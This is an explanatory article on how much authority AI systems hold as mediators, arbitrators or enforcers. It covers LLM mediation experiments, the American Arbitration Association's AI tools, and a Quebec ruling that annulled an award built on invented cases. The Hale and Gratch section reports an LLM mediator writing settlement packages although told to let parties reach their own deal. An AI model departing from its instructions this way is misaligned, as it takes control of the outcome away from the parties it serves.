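# AI as Mediator, Arbitrator or Enforcer: How Much Authority Each Role Gives It

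## What separates a mediator, an arbitrator and an enforcer?

People who cannot settle a dispute or complete a deal on their own often bring in an intermediary, a third party that helps them do so. Intermediaries differ mainly in how much they may decide. A mediator helps the parties work towards an agreement that either can refuse. An arbitrator issues a ruling that the parties promised in advance to accept. An enforcer makes the outcome happen whether or not the loser cooperates. Courts do most of the enforcing, but anyone who holds the disputed money can do it too.

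Software has helped resolve disputes since the 1990s, when eBay built a partly automated system for complaints between its buyers and sellers. Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin, two scholars of online disputes, named the technology the "fourth party", which may support the human third party or replace it. In *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy trace that history up to large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind current chatbots), which can reword hostile messages, suggest interventions to a mediator and steer the parties towards a settlement. Their review of surveys and experiments found that people's acceptance of an AI in legal settings depends partly on how much decision-making authority it has. A common claim is that people stay in control as long as the AI only makes suggestions. Whether that is right depends on what each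 role takes from the parties, which a small invented dispute can illustrate.

A restaurant owner pays a furniture maker $10,000 in advance for a batch of chairs, and many of them arrive wobbly. The buyer wants the $10,000 back, but the seller blames careless assembly and offers $2,000. Both sides think the buyer has a 60% chance of winning the full sum in court, and each would spend $3,000 on legal fees it could not recover. If they go to trial, the buyer can expect to gain $3,000 ($6,000 minus legal fees) and the seller can expect to lose $9,000 ($6,000 plus legal fees). These are their outside options, meaning what each can expect if it refuses to settle. Any refund between $3,000 and $9,000 leaves both better off than a trial.

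### Passing messages and proposing terms

Facilitative mediation is the lightest help a mediator can give. The mediator carries messages and asks questions to help the parties find their own settlement, but doesn't propose one. The seller may not know, for instance, that the restaurant opens in three weeks and that the buyer would rather have sound chairs than a refund. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators in the United States and the United Arab Emirates for *MedAIting with the Mediators*. Thirteen described meeting each side separately to ask questions that are hard to raise in front of an opponent, such as whether a party could actually pay what it is about to promise. Either party can refuse to agree if it dislikes where the talks are heading.

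In evaluative mediation, the mediator assesses the case or proposes terms, but still does not bind anyone. Our mediator might tell the buyer in private that the photographs do not show who assembled the chairs, and that a judge will notice. The legal scholar Leonard Riskin turned the distinction into a grid, which *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (Riskin, 1996) offers partly as a help in choosing a mediator. One axis runs from facilitative to evaluative, and the other from a narrow to a broad view of the problem. On a narrow view, the dispute is only about the refund, so an evaluative mediator predicts what a court would award, while a facilitative one asks each side to weigh its own legal case. On a broad view, the buyer's plan to open four more restaurants also matters. An evaluative mediator might then propose a discount on the next order, and a facilitative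 one would ask the parties what sort of future business could make up for the bad batch.

Many mediators came to treat the two styles as rival schools. *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's law blog, calls these models very misleading and notes that Riskin himself has criticised the framework. The interviews partly support the critics, because style seems to depend on the setting. Garcia Ayala and colleagues found business and small-claims mediators more directive, which they attributed to ties with the courts, while divorce and workplace mediators mostly stayed facilitative. The labels probably describe what a mediator does at a given moment better than what kind of mediator she is.

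The clearest evaluative act is the mediator's proposal, a single set of terms that each side privately accepts or rejects. Suppose a buyer has lowered their claim to $7,000, the seller has raised their offer to $4,000, and neither will move again. The mediator proposes $6,000 to both. Under the procedure in the SDNY Mediator Advisory Committee's *SDNY Mediator Tip Sheet* (2022), written for mediators at the federal trial court in Manhattan, they have a deal if both accept. If either refuses, the mediator tells them only that there is no deal. A seller who accepted $6,000 can therefore go back to insisting on $4,000, and the buyer will not know that more was available. Advocate's *Mediator settlement proposals*, an article for trial lawyers, points out a limit to this secrecy. When a two-party proposal fails, a side that accepted it learns that the other side refused.

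A mediator who proposes a settlement figure looks for the one both sides are most likely to accept, and does not base it on a legal evaluation of the case. JAMS (2014), a private American provider of mediators and arbitrators, gives the example of a plaintiff who demands $250,000 and a defendant who offers $190,000, where the mediator looks for such a figure in between. The Manhattan tip sheet also treats the figure as an estimate of where the case might settle now, not of what it is worth. It warns that lawyers may misreport this and tell a client that the mediator thinks the client should settle for that sum. It also asks mediators to try everything else first, because a proposal shifts the work of finding a settlement to the mediator, and mediation is premised on the parties doing that work themselves.

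The law protects a party's right to refuse a settlement in mediation until that party agrees to one. UNCITRAL (2018), the United Nations body that drafts template trade laws for states to adopt, defines mediation as a process in which the mediator has no authority to impose a solution. Under its model law for cross-border business disputes, a mediator may propose terms at any stage, and either party may end the mediation by declaring it over. Neither may later use the mediator's proposal, or the other side's willingness to accept it, as evidence in court. Once the parties conclude a settlement, it is binding and enforceable. A seller who signs for $6,000 and regrets it the next day needs a legal reason to get out. Under the model law's rules for written international settlements, such reasons include incapacity, an invalid agreement, and a serious breach of standards by the mediator without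 which the party would not have signed.

### Ruling

Now suppose the sales contract for the chairs contained an arbitration clause. In arbitration, the parties agree beforehand to be bound by a third party's final ruling, called the award. The arbitrator looks at the photographs, hears both sides and awards the buyer $8,000. The award binds the seller even if the seller objects to the amount, because the seller agreed to the procedure months earlier by signing the contract.

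To escape the award, the seller must ask a court to annul it, and the grounds are few. In the United States, they are listed in section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act (OpenJurist, *9 USC 10*). A court may annul an award if a party obtained it by corruption, fraud or undue means, if the arbitrators were evidently partial or corrupt, if they committed misconduct such as refusing to hear relevant evidence, or if they exceeded their powers. None of these grounds applies if an honest arbitrator heard all the evidence but was wrong about who had assembled the chairs. In a case published by FindLaw, however, two lower courts held that section 10 could not justify annulling the award before them, and the Supreme Court reversed them, citing the provisions on undue means and partiality.

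After an arbitrator makes an award, the seller still has the $10,000 and may refuse to pay. The arbitrator doesn't enforce the award, so the buyer who won $8,000 may have to ask a court to turn it into a judgment and have the court's officers collect the money. The statute's table of contents, in Justia's *United States Code, 2024 Edition, Title 9* (2024), lists separate sections on confirming an award, on annulling it, and on judgment and enforcement.

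Moving from suggesting to ruling is a large step, and UNCITRAL's model law bars a mediator from becoming the arbitrator of the same dispute unless the parties agree. A buyer who has admitted to the mediator that the kitchen staff assembled half the chairs without reading the instructions would not want the same person to issue the award. A buyer who expected the mediator to become the arbitrator would keep quiet, or would treat every suggestion as a preview of the ruling.

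### Holding and releasing the money

Enforcement means making an outcome happen whether or not the losing party cooperates. A court can do this after the fact by seizing assets. With escrow, the parties arrange it in advance by having a third party hold money or goods until set conditions are met.

Suppose the buyer had instead paid the $10,000 to an online marketplace, which would hold it until sound chairs were delivered and whose terms let it decide what counts as sound. The marketplace looks at the same photographs as the arbitrator, reaches the same view, and that afternoon sends $8,000 back to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. After the arbitrator's award, the seller could refuse to pay, and the buyer would have to go to court to collect. The marketplace has already moved the money, so whoever is unhappy with its decision must sue to get money back. A buyer who believes the refund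 should have been the full $10,000 still has the right to sue, but it would make no financial sense to spend $3,000 on a lawsuit to recover $2,000.

Not every escrow agent has this much power. Some release the money only when both parties sign a joint instruction. Such an agent controls the $10,000 but doesn't decide how to split it. A party that dislikes the proposed split can withhold its signature, and the money then stays in escrow, which may suit one side much better than the other.

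### Three powers in one word

"Authority" includes three powers, and a role can have one without the others: writing the terms, making them binding without anyone's further consent, and controlling the assets. The table applies these powers to the chairs.

| Intermediary | Who writes the terms | Who must still consent afterwards | Who controls the $10,000 | How a party escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
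| Facilitative mediator | The parties | Both parties | The seller | Does not agree |
| Mediator making a proposal | The mediator | Both parties | The seller | Says no |
| Arbitrator | The arbitrator | Nobody | The seller, until a court enforces the award | Asks a court to annul the award |
| Escrow agent acting on joint instructions | The parties | Both parties | The agent | Withholds the instruction |
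| Marketplace that rules and holds the money | The marketplace | Nobody | The marketplace | Sues to get money back |

Other combinations exist. In final-offer arbitration, each party submits a figure and the arbitrator must pick one of the two, so the arbitrator binds the parties without writing the terms. A mediator could also hold the deposit while making proposals. Both parties could still say no, but a buyer who needs the cash for new chairs would go without it for as long as they refused. The same three questions apply to an AI system, and a reader can't answer any of them from a product label such as "AI mediator".

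The table records only who has the right to do what, and someone without the right to decide may still settle what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions, whoever holds the right. In their model, a subordinate recommends a project to a boss, who may choose any project. With probability *E*, the boss learns enough to judge the projects herself and picks her favourite. Otherwise she knows nothing about them, and if the subordinate is informed (probability *e*), she does best to approve his recommendation, because their interests overlap enough that his choice is better for her than a blind pick or no project. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. A boss with too many decisions to make, or too little time for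 each, has a low *E* and approves many projects she would have rejected on a closer look.

In a mediation, the buyer is like the boss and the mediator like the subordinate. If the buyer has a 20% chance of working out what the claim is worth and the mediator has a 90% chance, the mediator's view prevails 72% of the time, although the buyer could have refused every time. The comparison is loose because a mediation has two bosses with opposed interests, and either can block the deal. The mediator can still influence the terms. Proposals of $4,000 and $8,000 both beat a trial for both parties, so if each compares the offer only with going to court, each will accept either figure. By choosing between them, the mediator can move $4,000 from one party to the other without overruling anybody. The way a proposal is presented may add to this influence. Advocate's article describes a mediator whose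 one-page form has a large box marked "Accepted" and a little box marked "Rejected".

### The other "mediator"

Game theorists often use "mediator" in a different sense. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define it as a reliable entity that asks players for the right to play on their behalf and then behaves in a way fixed in advance. Players may always decline and act for themselves. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave LLM agents a mediator of this type, which played for the agents that delegated to it and chose their moves based on how many had done so. In a new sale of chairs, the buyer would hand over the payment and the seller the shipment, and the mediator would complete the exchange only if both had signed up. "Executing mediator" is a less confusing name for it. Each party consents before the mediator acts and cannot refuse afterwards, so it is closer to the marketplace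 holding the $10,000 than to the mediator in Manhattan waiting for two answers.

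## What does an AI do when it may only suggest a settlement?

An AI mediator that cannot bind the parties or control their money can influence them only through the messages it writes. Online dispute systems suggested settlements before LLMs arrived, mostly by calculation. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025) lists several. The Brazilian platform +Acordo calculates an offer from the details of a claim and preset parameters, and Rechtwijzer, in the Netherlands, collected each side's priorities and recommended solutions. An LLM can also follow the parties' argument and join in. The 2023 prototype LLMediator could reword an angry message or draft a message for a human mediator. A year later, Jinzhe Tan and colleagues had LLMs choose interventions and write messages for made-up disputes, a test that Losey's *Can AI Replace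 Human Mediators?* presented to mediators as groundbreaking. The LLMs did at least as well as novice humans, but the test had no real parties who could respond to the messages.

### Deciding when to step in

The system first has to decide whether to write anything, because a mediator who comments on every message is a nuisance. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues tested that decision on 1,782 recorded arguments between people playing a buyer and a seller. The buyer thinks he ordered a Kobe Bryant jersey and received a generic one, the seller thinks the listing never mentioned Bryant, and each has posted a bad review of the other. After every exchange, GPT-4 read the conversation so far, rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10, picked a reason (escalation, deadlock, misunderstanding or an unreasonable demand) and wrote a message. Its ratings averaged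 5.5 in disputes that ended without a deal and 3.2 in those that settled. Part of that gap comes from late exchanges, when the talks were obviously collapsing. The researchers also showed 106 people an LLM's message next to one by an untrained human, and 71 preferred the LLM's.

They then ran 98 new disputes with a novice human mediator in the chat. These settled about as often when the novice stepped in (81%) as when the novice stayed silent (77%). In the half of disputes where the novice's timing was closer to what an LLM would have chosen, 11% failed, compared with 29% in the other half, a difference just short of statistical significance. But the more LLM-like half probably includes many calm disputes that would have settled anyway, where the novice stayed silent and the LLM would have too. A second measure avoids that problem by covering only disputes in which the novice spoke. On this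 measure, novices who intervened for the same kinds of reasons as the LLM had significantly fewer failures.

### A live test with an angry buyer

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, put an LLM into the live chat, using the same quarrel over the jersey. After each message from the buyer or the seller, a small, fast model (GPT-5 mini) rated from 1 to 10 whether to intervene. If the score was above 7, a larger model (GPT-5) wrote and posted a message. Otherwise the turn passed to the other side without the delay of running the larger model. The instructions were to let the parties resolve the dispute on their own if possible, intervene if necessary, stay neutral and seek a voluntary agreement.

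The AI mediator starts with information that a human mediator usually has to draw out in private meetings. Before the dispute, each side divides 100 points among four issues: the refund, the buyer's review, the seller's review and apologies. The mediator can see both allocations. In this experiment, the buyer always put 57 points on getting a refund and 14 on keeping the bad review up. A seller might put 60 points on getting that review removed and 20 on refusing the refund. If the seller pays and the buyer deletes the review, the buyer scores 57 and the seller 60. If neither gives way, the buyer scores 14 and the seller 20. The mediator can spot this trade at once, but a buyer and seller who are exchanging insults may never find it.

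The experiment had 164 human sellers. The buyer was always GPT-4o, because many human buyers in the earlier recordings never got angry enough to need a mediator. Each seller had an AI mediator, a novice human mediator recruited online, or no mediator, and learned only afterwards which of the others were AI. After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk away, and if either walked away, everyone lost their bonus. In the table, an opening is any point where the mediator could have stepped in, which was after each message from either side.

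| Mediator | Disputes | Ended in a walk-away | Mediator's messages per dispute | Openings used to suggest a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% | 7.1 | 38% |
| Novice human | 50 | 58.0% | 6.2 | 7% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% | – | – |

The disputes with an AI mediator had the fewest walk-aways, but the differences are not statistically significant, and the groups were too small to show whether the AI reduced walk-aways. By a standard calculation, the results are compatible with anything from the AI preventing about 25 walk-aways per 100 disputes, compared with no mediator, to it causing about 11 more.

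The evidence on emotion is stronger. Another LLM scored the anger, fear and sadness in each of the seller's messages on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after them. It did not fall significantly around the human mediators' messages. Nor did it fall in the unmediated disputes at the points where the small model would have stepped in, so the sellers were probably not just cooling off by themselves. Positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14 around the AI's messages, but the three groups did not differ reliably. The emotion scores are rough. They agreed moderately with human readers on anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly at all on fear (0.03).

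Hale and Gratch also added up both sides' points to get a joint score. Trades can raise this score more when the sides have different priorities. They measured that difference as one minus the cosine similarity of the two sides' lists of points, which is 0 if the lists have the same proportions and 1 if the sides care about entirely separate issues. The more the priorities differed, the better the AI-mediated pairs did compared with the human-mediated ones. This pattern was significant for the seller's score (p = 0.04) but narrowly missed significance for the joint score (p = 0.056). A walk-away counts as zero, so some of the advantage may come from reaching more deals rather than better ones.

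All of these results come from people arguing with a machine, and Hale and Gratch acknowledge that they may not carry over to disputes between two humans. They also acknowledge that their human mediators were untrained crowd workers. A professional might have calmed the sellers as well as the AI did.

### From helping to proposing

The AI and human mediators wrote about equally often, but their messages differed. One human told the parties that both would have to make some compromises. One of the AI's messages proposed two complete packages. In the first, the buyer would apologise, and the seller would remove a review and give a 20% store credit, which was not one of the four issues in the experiment. In the second, the buyer would return the jersey for a full refund and pay for shipping, and both parties would post neutral updates.

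Hale and Gratch remark that LLM mediators may "natively" fit evaluative mediation, because they suggest solutions. The set-up could be part of the cause, since the mediators' task included finding agreements that benefit both sides, and suggesting trades is an obvious way to do that for a mediator who has both lists of priorities. But the human mediators had the same task and lists, plus a cash bonus for finding joint gains, and they seldom suggested a trade. The parties could refuse every package the AI offered, but the AI was writing many of the terms they discussed, even though it had been told to let them work things out on their own.

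A stricter prompt may restrain an LLM. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, built a system that prepares one person for a mediation and whose instructions include the rule "Do not offer solutions". One module estimates the person's priorities and mood, a second writes each reply, and a third approves or rejects the reply before the person sees it. A fourth writes a report for the human mediator. The rule does not fully prevent proposals. The approving module checks for faults such as length, repetition and empty praise, but its listed grounds for rejection do not include proposals. In a sample exchange about household chores, the system advises a user who refuses to dust or vacuum to pair that refusal with a chore they would do, which already outlines a trade.

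Bergen and Kraus compared the system with professional mediators. Thirty-eight students spent eight to ten minutes with one or the other, preparing for an imaginary dispute with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Trust in the mediator rose by similar amounts in both groups, and the AI estimated the students' preferences with about a third less error than the professionals did. Almost 37% of the AI's messages affirmed what the student had said, against 19% for the humans. Afterwards, the students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important. The samples are small, but the results suggest that an AI can harden someone's position without proposing anything. New prompts, tested on 22 more students, cut the affirming messages to 17%. The students never negotiated, so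 the study could not show whether any of this helps people settle.

Dyspute.ai's AI mediator, Adri, handles small disputes such as withheld deposits and missing refunds. It interviews each side privately about what happened and what would resolve the dispute, then immediately sends both a non-binding settlement proposal. Renee Jackson, the company's founder, says in Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri* that this avoids the gamesmanship over who makes the first offer. Unlike a mediator who follows the Manhattan court's tip sheet, Adri starts with a proposal and shows each party how the other voted on it. If a tenant votes to accept $600 of a $1,000 deposit, the landlord learns that the tenant would settle for $600, even if the landlord votes no.

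The parties can then vote on revised proposals, make counteroffers or edit the terms. Adri's test version ran with no human involved, and many testers said they would be more comfortable if there were one. Since January 2026 the company has sold the service to mediators, who can read everything, including the private chats, and decide when to step in. Jackson defends the design by arguing that most of these disputes get no mediator today because one would cost more than the claim is worth. When Mediation Magazine interviewed her, the pilot programmes were only starting to produce case data, so there was no settlement rate yet.

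Professional mediators seem to want a more modest role for AI. Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed 21 of them, and 16 were interested in an AI that would support a session without taking it over. Parties may have mixed feelings. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) describes 12 students who tried an AI mediator in a scripted team disagreement. They felt it softened the argument and made it easier to concede. But when they imagined versions that would guide or challenge a team more actively, they doubted these would be neutral.

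### Improving a deal that already exists

The largest of these trials involved a sale rather than a quarrel. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, recruited 344 people to negotiate with each other over the sale of a web domain, which a teacher had bought by mistake and a small business owner wanted. In half of the experiment, the process ended when the parties struck a deal. In the other half, an LLM (GPT-4.1) interviewed each side confidentially after the deal, and a second prompt turned the two interviews into a new proposal. The proposal replaced the original deal only if both sides accepted it. The negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa suggested this procedure in 1985 and called it a post-settlement settlement.

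People can safely reveal more once they have agreed on a deal. A buyer who needs the domain for a product launch hides the deadline while the price is open, because the seller could hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can mention the deadline, and the seller can admit to wanting a quick sale. Either side can refuse the AI's proposal and keep the deal it already has.

The pairs adopted the AI's proposal 87% of the time. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms, which the parties' own agreements almost never contained. People in these pairs rated their satisfaction with the final deal 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale. Older software did much worse at this. Yang and Nyarko cite a 2016 study of a system called Inspire, in which only 21 of the 163 pairs whose deals could be improved went on to improve them. Those pairs had to reopen the negotiation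 with each other, whereas the LLM drafted new terms that the parties only had to accept or reject.

Yang and Nyarko take the 87% as a sign that the AI routinely found terms that left at least one party better off and neither worse off. That follows only if people turn down proposals that are bad for them. Some may have accepted because the proposal came from a neutral-sounding assistant that had just listened to them. The comparison group got neither an interview nor a proposal, so the experiment cannot separate the value of the new terms from the effect of being interviewed.

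### Predicting the ruling

An AI can also influence a settlement when only one side uses it. In March the American Arbitration Association (2026), a large private provider of arbitration, announced the Resolution Simulator, which predicts how an arbitrator might decide a case. It uses the same reasoning as the association's AI Arbitrator, which drafts awards for a human arbitrator to revise. According to the association's *Resolution Simulator* page, one party uploads the claims, counterclaims, evidence and legal authorities for both sides. The system extracts the main issues for the user to correct or confirm, then analyses each issue, citing the documents, and writes a simulated decision. The decision is not binding, and no human arbitrator reviews or edits it, according to the association's *Resolution Simulator* (2026) overview sheet. The law firm Dechert expected the tool in June, but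 the association later listed August on its page as the launch date, for commercial and construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone.

The output goes to the party that uploaded the documents. The American Arbitration Association suggests using it to develop a negotiation strategy or to bring a client's expectations into line with its lawyer's. Suppose the chair maker's lawyer uploads the photographs, the contract and her own summary of the restaurant's complaint, and the simulated decision awards the restaurant $4,000. If the chair maker trusts the simulation, its expected loss from fighting the claim, including legal fees, falls from $9,000 to $7,000. It will now refuse to pay an $8,000 refund that it would have agreed to the day before, and the restaurant won't know why.

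The seller could also show the buyer the simulated decision. A buyer who believes it would expect to get only $1,000 by fighting on, which is the $4,000 award minus fees, so an offer of $2,000 would look generous. But the seller's lawyer wrote the summary of the buyer's case, and she probably wouldn't have shown the buyer a simulation that awarded $9,000. A sensible buyer would give the simulation little weight for these reasons, though a buyer without a lawyer might not.

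The association calls the tool neutral by design because it weighs both sides' arguments. Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine?* warns that the tool may reinforce the story of whoever submits the documents, and that a party with more resources could use the result to press the other into a poor settlement. The article assumes parties will use the tool once arbitration has begun, when both sides' papers exist, but the association promotes it mainly for use before filing, when the user may have to guess the opponent's arguments. The article contrasts the tool with SCC Express, a service of the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's arbitration institute. Both parties must agree to use that service, and a human expert hears them both and gives a non-binding assessment within 21 days.

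Mediation providers have asked Dyspute.ai for something similar, a score for the strength of each claim. Jackson has held off on adding one, partly because LLMs tend to assess anyone's case optimistically and she does not want parties to rely on a promised win.

There is little public evidence on how good such predictions are. In Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?*, the developer of an experimental service called Claudius ADR describes testing an LLM on 12 past disputes. The developer led it through a summary of each dispute, the possible outcomes at trial, their probabilities and an expected value, then asked for a settlement figure. Every figure was within 10% of what the parties had agreed. However, the developer had already refined the prompts, possibly on the same 12 cases, and the parties never saw the figures. The developer doubts that people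 would take a number from an AI seriously if it simply appeared on the screen. Claudius is therefore meant to show the parties a short summary, then a fuller analysis, and to offer a figure only once they trust the service.

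## How does an AI-drafted ruling become binding?

The software behind the Resolution Simulator also drafts awards in real arbitrations. An AI's draft has no legal force until a human arbitrator signs it. The signed award is binding because the parties agreed beforehand to accept the outcome, and a court can enforce it like any other award. The law is much less certain when an arbitrator uses an AI without the parties' agreement, or when the parties want an AI to decide alone.

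### The AI Arbitrator, step by step

The American Arbitration Association launched its AI Arbitrator on 3 November 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described it as the first tool that a major arbitration provider has used to generate awards. It handles two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone, and only if both parties opt in (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, helped to build it. The developers trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*, 2025). Its drafts should therefore resemble those awards, including any mistakes the arbitrators who wrote them tended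 to make.

Suppose the restaurant owner is also in a dispute with the contractor who rebuilt the kitchen. The contractor wants $40,000 for extra work that the owner denies ordering. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the contractor files the claim online and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fee and the human arbitrator's pay. The owner then has ten business days to agree to the process. If the owner refuses, the contractor gets the $2,500 back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if their contract provides for it.

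If the owner agrees, each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI extracts the claims and summarises each side's submission, and each side checks the summary of its own. The AI then writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and both sides can comment on it. If the account leaves out an email in which the owner told the contractor to "go ahead", the contractor can point this out.

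According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the AI summarises the key issues for the human arbitrator to edit, then analyses each one. The human can give it feedback on this analysis, which the parties do not see. The AI then drafts an award with brief reasons. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it.

The parties can therefore correct the AI's summary but not its reasoning. For example, the AI might take "go ahead" as approval of all the extra work when the owner meant only a new sink. The owner would have had nothing to object to in the summary, because it quoted the email accurately. Only the human arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award goes out. After that, the parties have ten business days to request corrections, but only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. If the arbitrator missed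 the mistake, the owner would owe $40,000, and the contractor could ask a court to enter judgment for it.

The parties can also agree at the start that the award will be advisory. The AI and the human arbitrator then do the same work as for a binding award, but under this agreement neither party has to comply with the result, and neither may cite it in a later case.

### How much the human decides

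The association says the AI does not decide cases on its own. Under its rules, both parties consent to have the AI "make a preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and finalises. This is consistent with the association's claim because the human holds the formal authority and may discard the draft. Who has the real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, depends on how often the human knows enough to disagree. An arbitrator who reads the whole file and forms a view of the kitchen dispute can treat the draft as a convenience, but one who reads only the draft will usually sign it.

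Some parts of the design favour careful review by the human arbitrators, who receive special training and can correct the summaries of the issues before the AI analyses them. Other parts favour signing quickly. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, and the parties pay the same fee however long the arbitrator spends on the case. The AI also selects the arbitrator from the association's roster. A party can object to the choice for reasons such as bias or a lack of diligence, but the AI also selects the replacement.

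The association does not seem to have published how often its human arbitrators change the drafts, which would be the most useful figure here. But a very low rate would be ambiguous, since it could mean that the drafts are excellent or that the arbitrators are not checking them carefully.

### Claimed savings and actual use

The American Arbitration Association advertises that its AI Arbitrator saves 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. It published similar figures before the launch, in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, and attributed them to early testing. The AI Arbitrator had not issued an award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), so those figures cannot have come from completed cases.

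Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports that the association has also projected that a typical small case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That would be a cut of 40–50%, about twice the advertised one. The time depends largely on the parties. If both use the full standard periods and neither asks for an extension, a case without a counterclaim takes 45 business days (nine weeks) from filing, plus the time for comments on the summaries. Forty of those days are for the parties to respond and file their papers, which the AI can do little to shorten.

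Bridget McCormack, then the association's chief executive, said in early 2026 that it had been flooded with requests to use the tool. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) quotes her remark from The Wall Street Journal. But both sides must agree before a case can start, and Quinn Emanuel partly attributed the absence of awards to this requirement. No later count of awards seems to be public.

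The American Arbitration Association had promised to add other industries, other kinds of dispute and larger claims in 2026. In June of that year, it still wrote in *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* that it may add more dispute types in the future. The rules already allow this, since they apply to any two-party dispute on the association's digital platform and do not mention construction.

### An award built on invented cases

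People who use the AI Arbitrator know that an AI will draft their award, but the parties to a dispute in Quebec had not agreed to this. Osman, a company that runs a residential care facility, wanted about C$1.2 million from a public health agency for a period when it had beds ready but received no payment. Their contract required written notice of any disagreement within 90 days. The agency gave what it called its final refusal in November 2021, and the association that represents Osman did not send the notice until August 2024. The two sides chose an arbitrator from a list of ten names. After a half-day hearing, he dismissed the claim because the notice came too late.

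Judge Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* on 22 April 2026. This appears to be the first time a state court has annulled an AI-drafted award, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*.

Osman and its association first argued that the 90-day limit unlawfully shortened the three years that Quebec law allows for such claims. The judge rejected this argument because a court may not annul an award over an arbitrator's legal error and, in any case, Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement.

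Second, they argued that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure, because he had let an AI do part of his job. He had supported his reasoning with a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. Nobody could find the article, the reference numbers of the decisions led to unrelated cases, and the award did not exist. The only other case citations in his ruling were in his summaries of the parties' arguments, so every authority he relied on himself was fictitious.

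The health agency objected that the court had no expert evidence that the arbitrator had used an AI. The judge replied that a civil case requires proof only on a balance of probabilities and that anyone could look up the references. He concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the result.

The citations alone don't support that conclusion, because they show that nobody checked the sources but not who made the decision. The notice was well over two years late, so the arbitrator could easily have decided the point himself and then asked a chatbot for supporting cases. The judge's explanation of why reasons matter partly answers this objection. He quoted the Court of Appeal's observation that people often discover a first impression is wrong only when they try to write down reasons for it. An arbitrator who has a machine write the reasons skips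 that test, even if he formed the first impression himself.

The judge annulled the award because the arbitrator had departed from the agreed procedure. He accepted that using AI is not itself a listed ground for annulment, and he did not ban arbitrators from using it. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to expect that person to make the decision and write the reasons. The arbitrator may still use research assistants, clerks, and help with translation or citations, but must remain responsible for the drafting. A court must also weigh how serious a breach is, whether it undermines the integrity of the process, and how far it affected the award. An award might therefore survive if the AI played a minimal part or affected only a minor issue. This one did not, because the invented cases were central to its reasoning and real research might have changed the arbitrator's mind.

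The judge ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. The new arbitrator may well dismiss the claim for the same reason, since the judgment does not change the fact that the notice was late.

Someone who loses a case before the AI Arbitrator would find this argument harder to use, because both sides agreed to a procedure that includes an AI draft. But they also agreed that a human would review and validate the draft, so a human arbitrator who signed it unread would be departing from the procedure too. That would be hard to prove. The Quebec parties could point to invented cases, but a draft with accurate citations would contain no such evidence. Under the association's rules, the parties also promise not to call the human arbitrator or the association's staff to testify in court.

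### A missed chance in California

A few months earlier, a federal court in California dismissed a similar complaint without deciding whether an arbitrator may let ChatGPT decide a case. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, LaPaglia, who was in a dispute with the video-game company Valve, accused an American Arbitration Association arbitrator of exceeding his authority by combining claims without consent and using ChatGPT to decide the case. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the petition in December 2025 because it had no jurisdiction. The petition raised no question of federal law, and the amount at stake did not meet the $75,000 threshold for federal courts to hear disputes between citizens of different states.

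David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that he doubts a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to annul an award in the United States. Courts there generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning. Quebec's courts face much the same restriction, which the judge respected by treating the citations as evidence of how the arbitrator had produced the award. An American lawyer could take a similar approach by arguing, as LaPaglia did, that an arbitrator who hands the decision to AI exceeds his powers.

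Arbitration bodies have issued guidelines on AI without waiting for the courts. Mayer Brown lists guidelines from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators and institutions in Stockholm, Vienna and China, among others. The American Arbitration Association's guidance requires arbitrators to exercise independent human judgment, check an AI's output against trusted sources and tell the parties which tools they used. Canada's Judicial Council says judges may not delegate their decisions to anyone, including a computer program. Such guidance can influence what a court thinks the parties were entitled to expect, though it is not law. The Quebec judge cited the Judicial Council's rule even though his case concerned an arbitrator.

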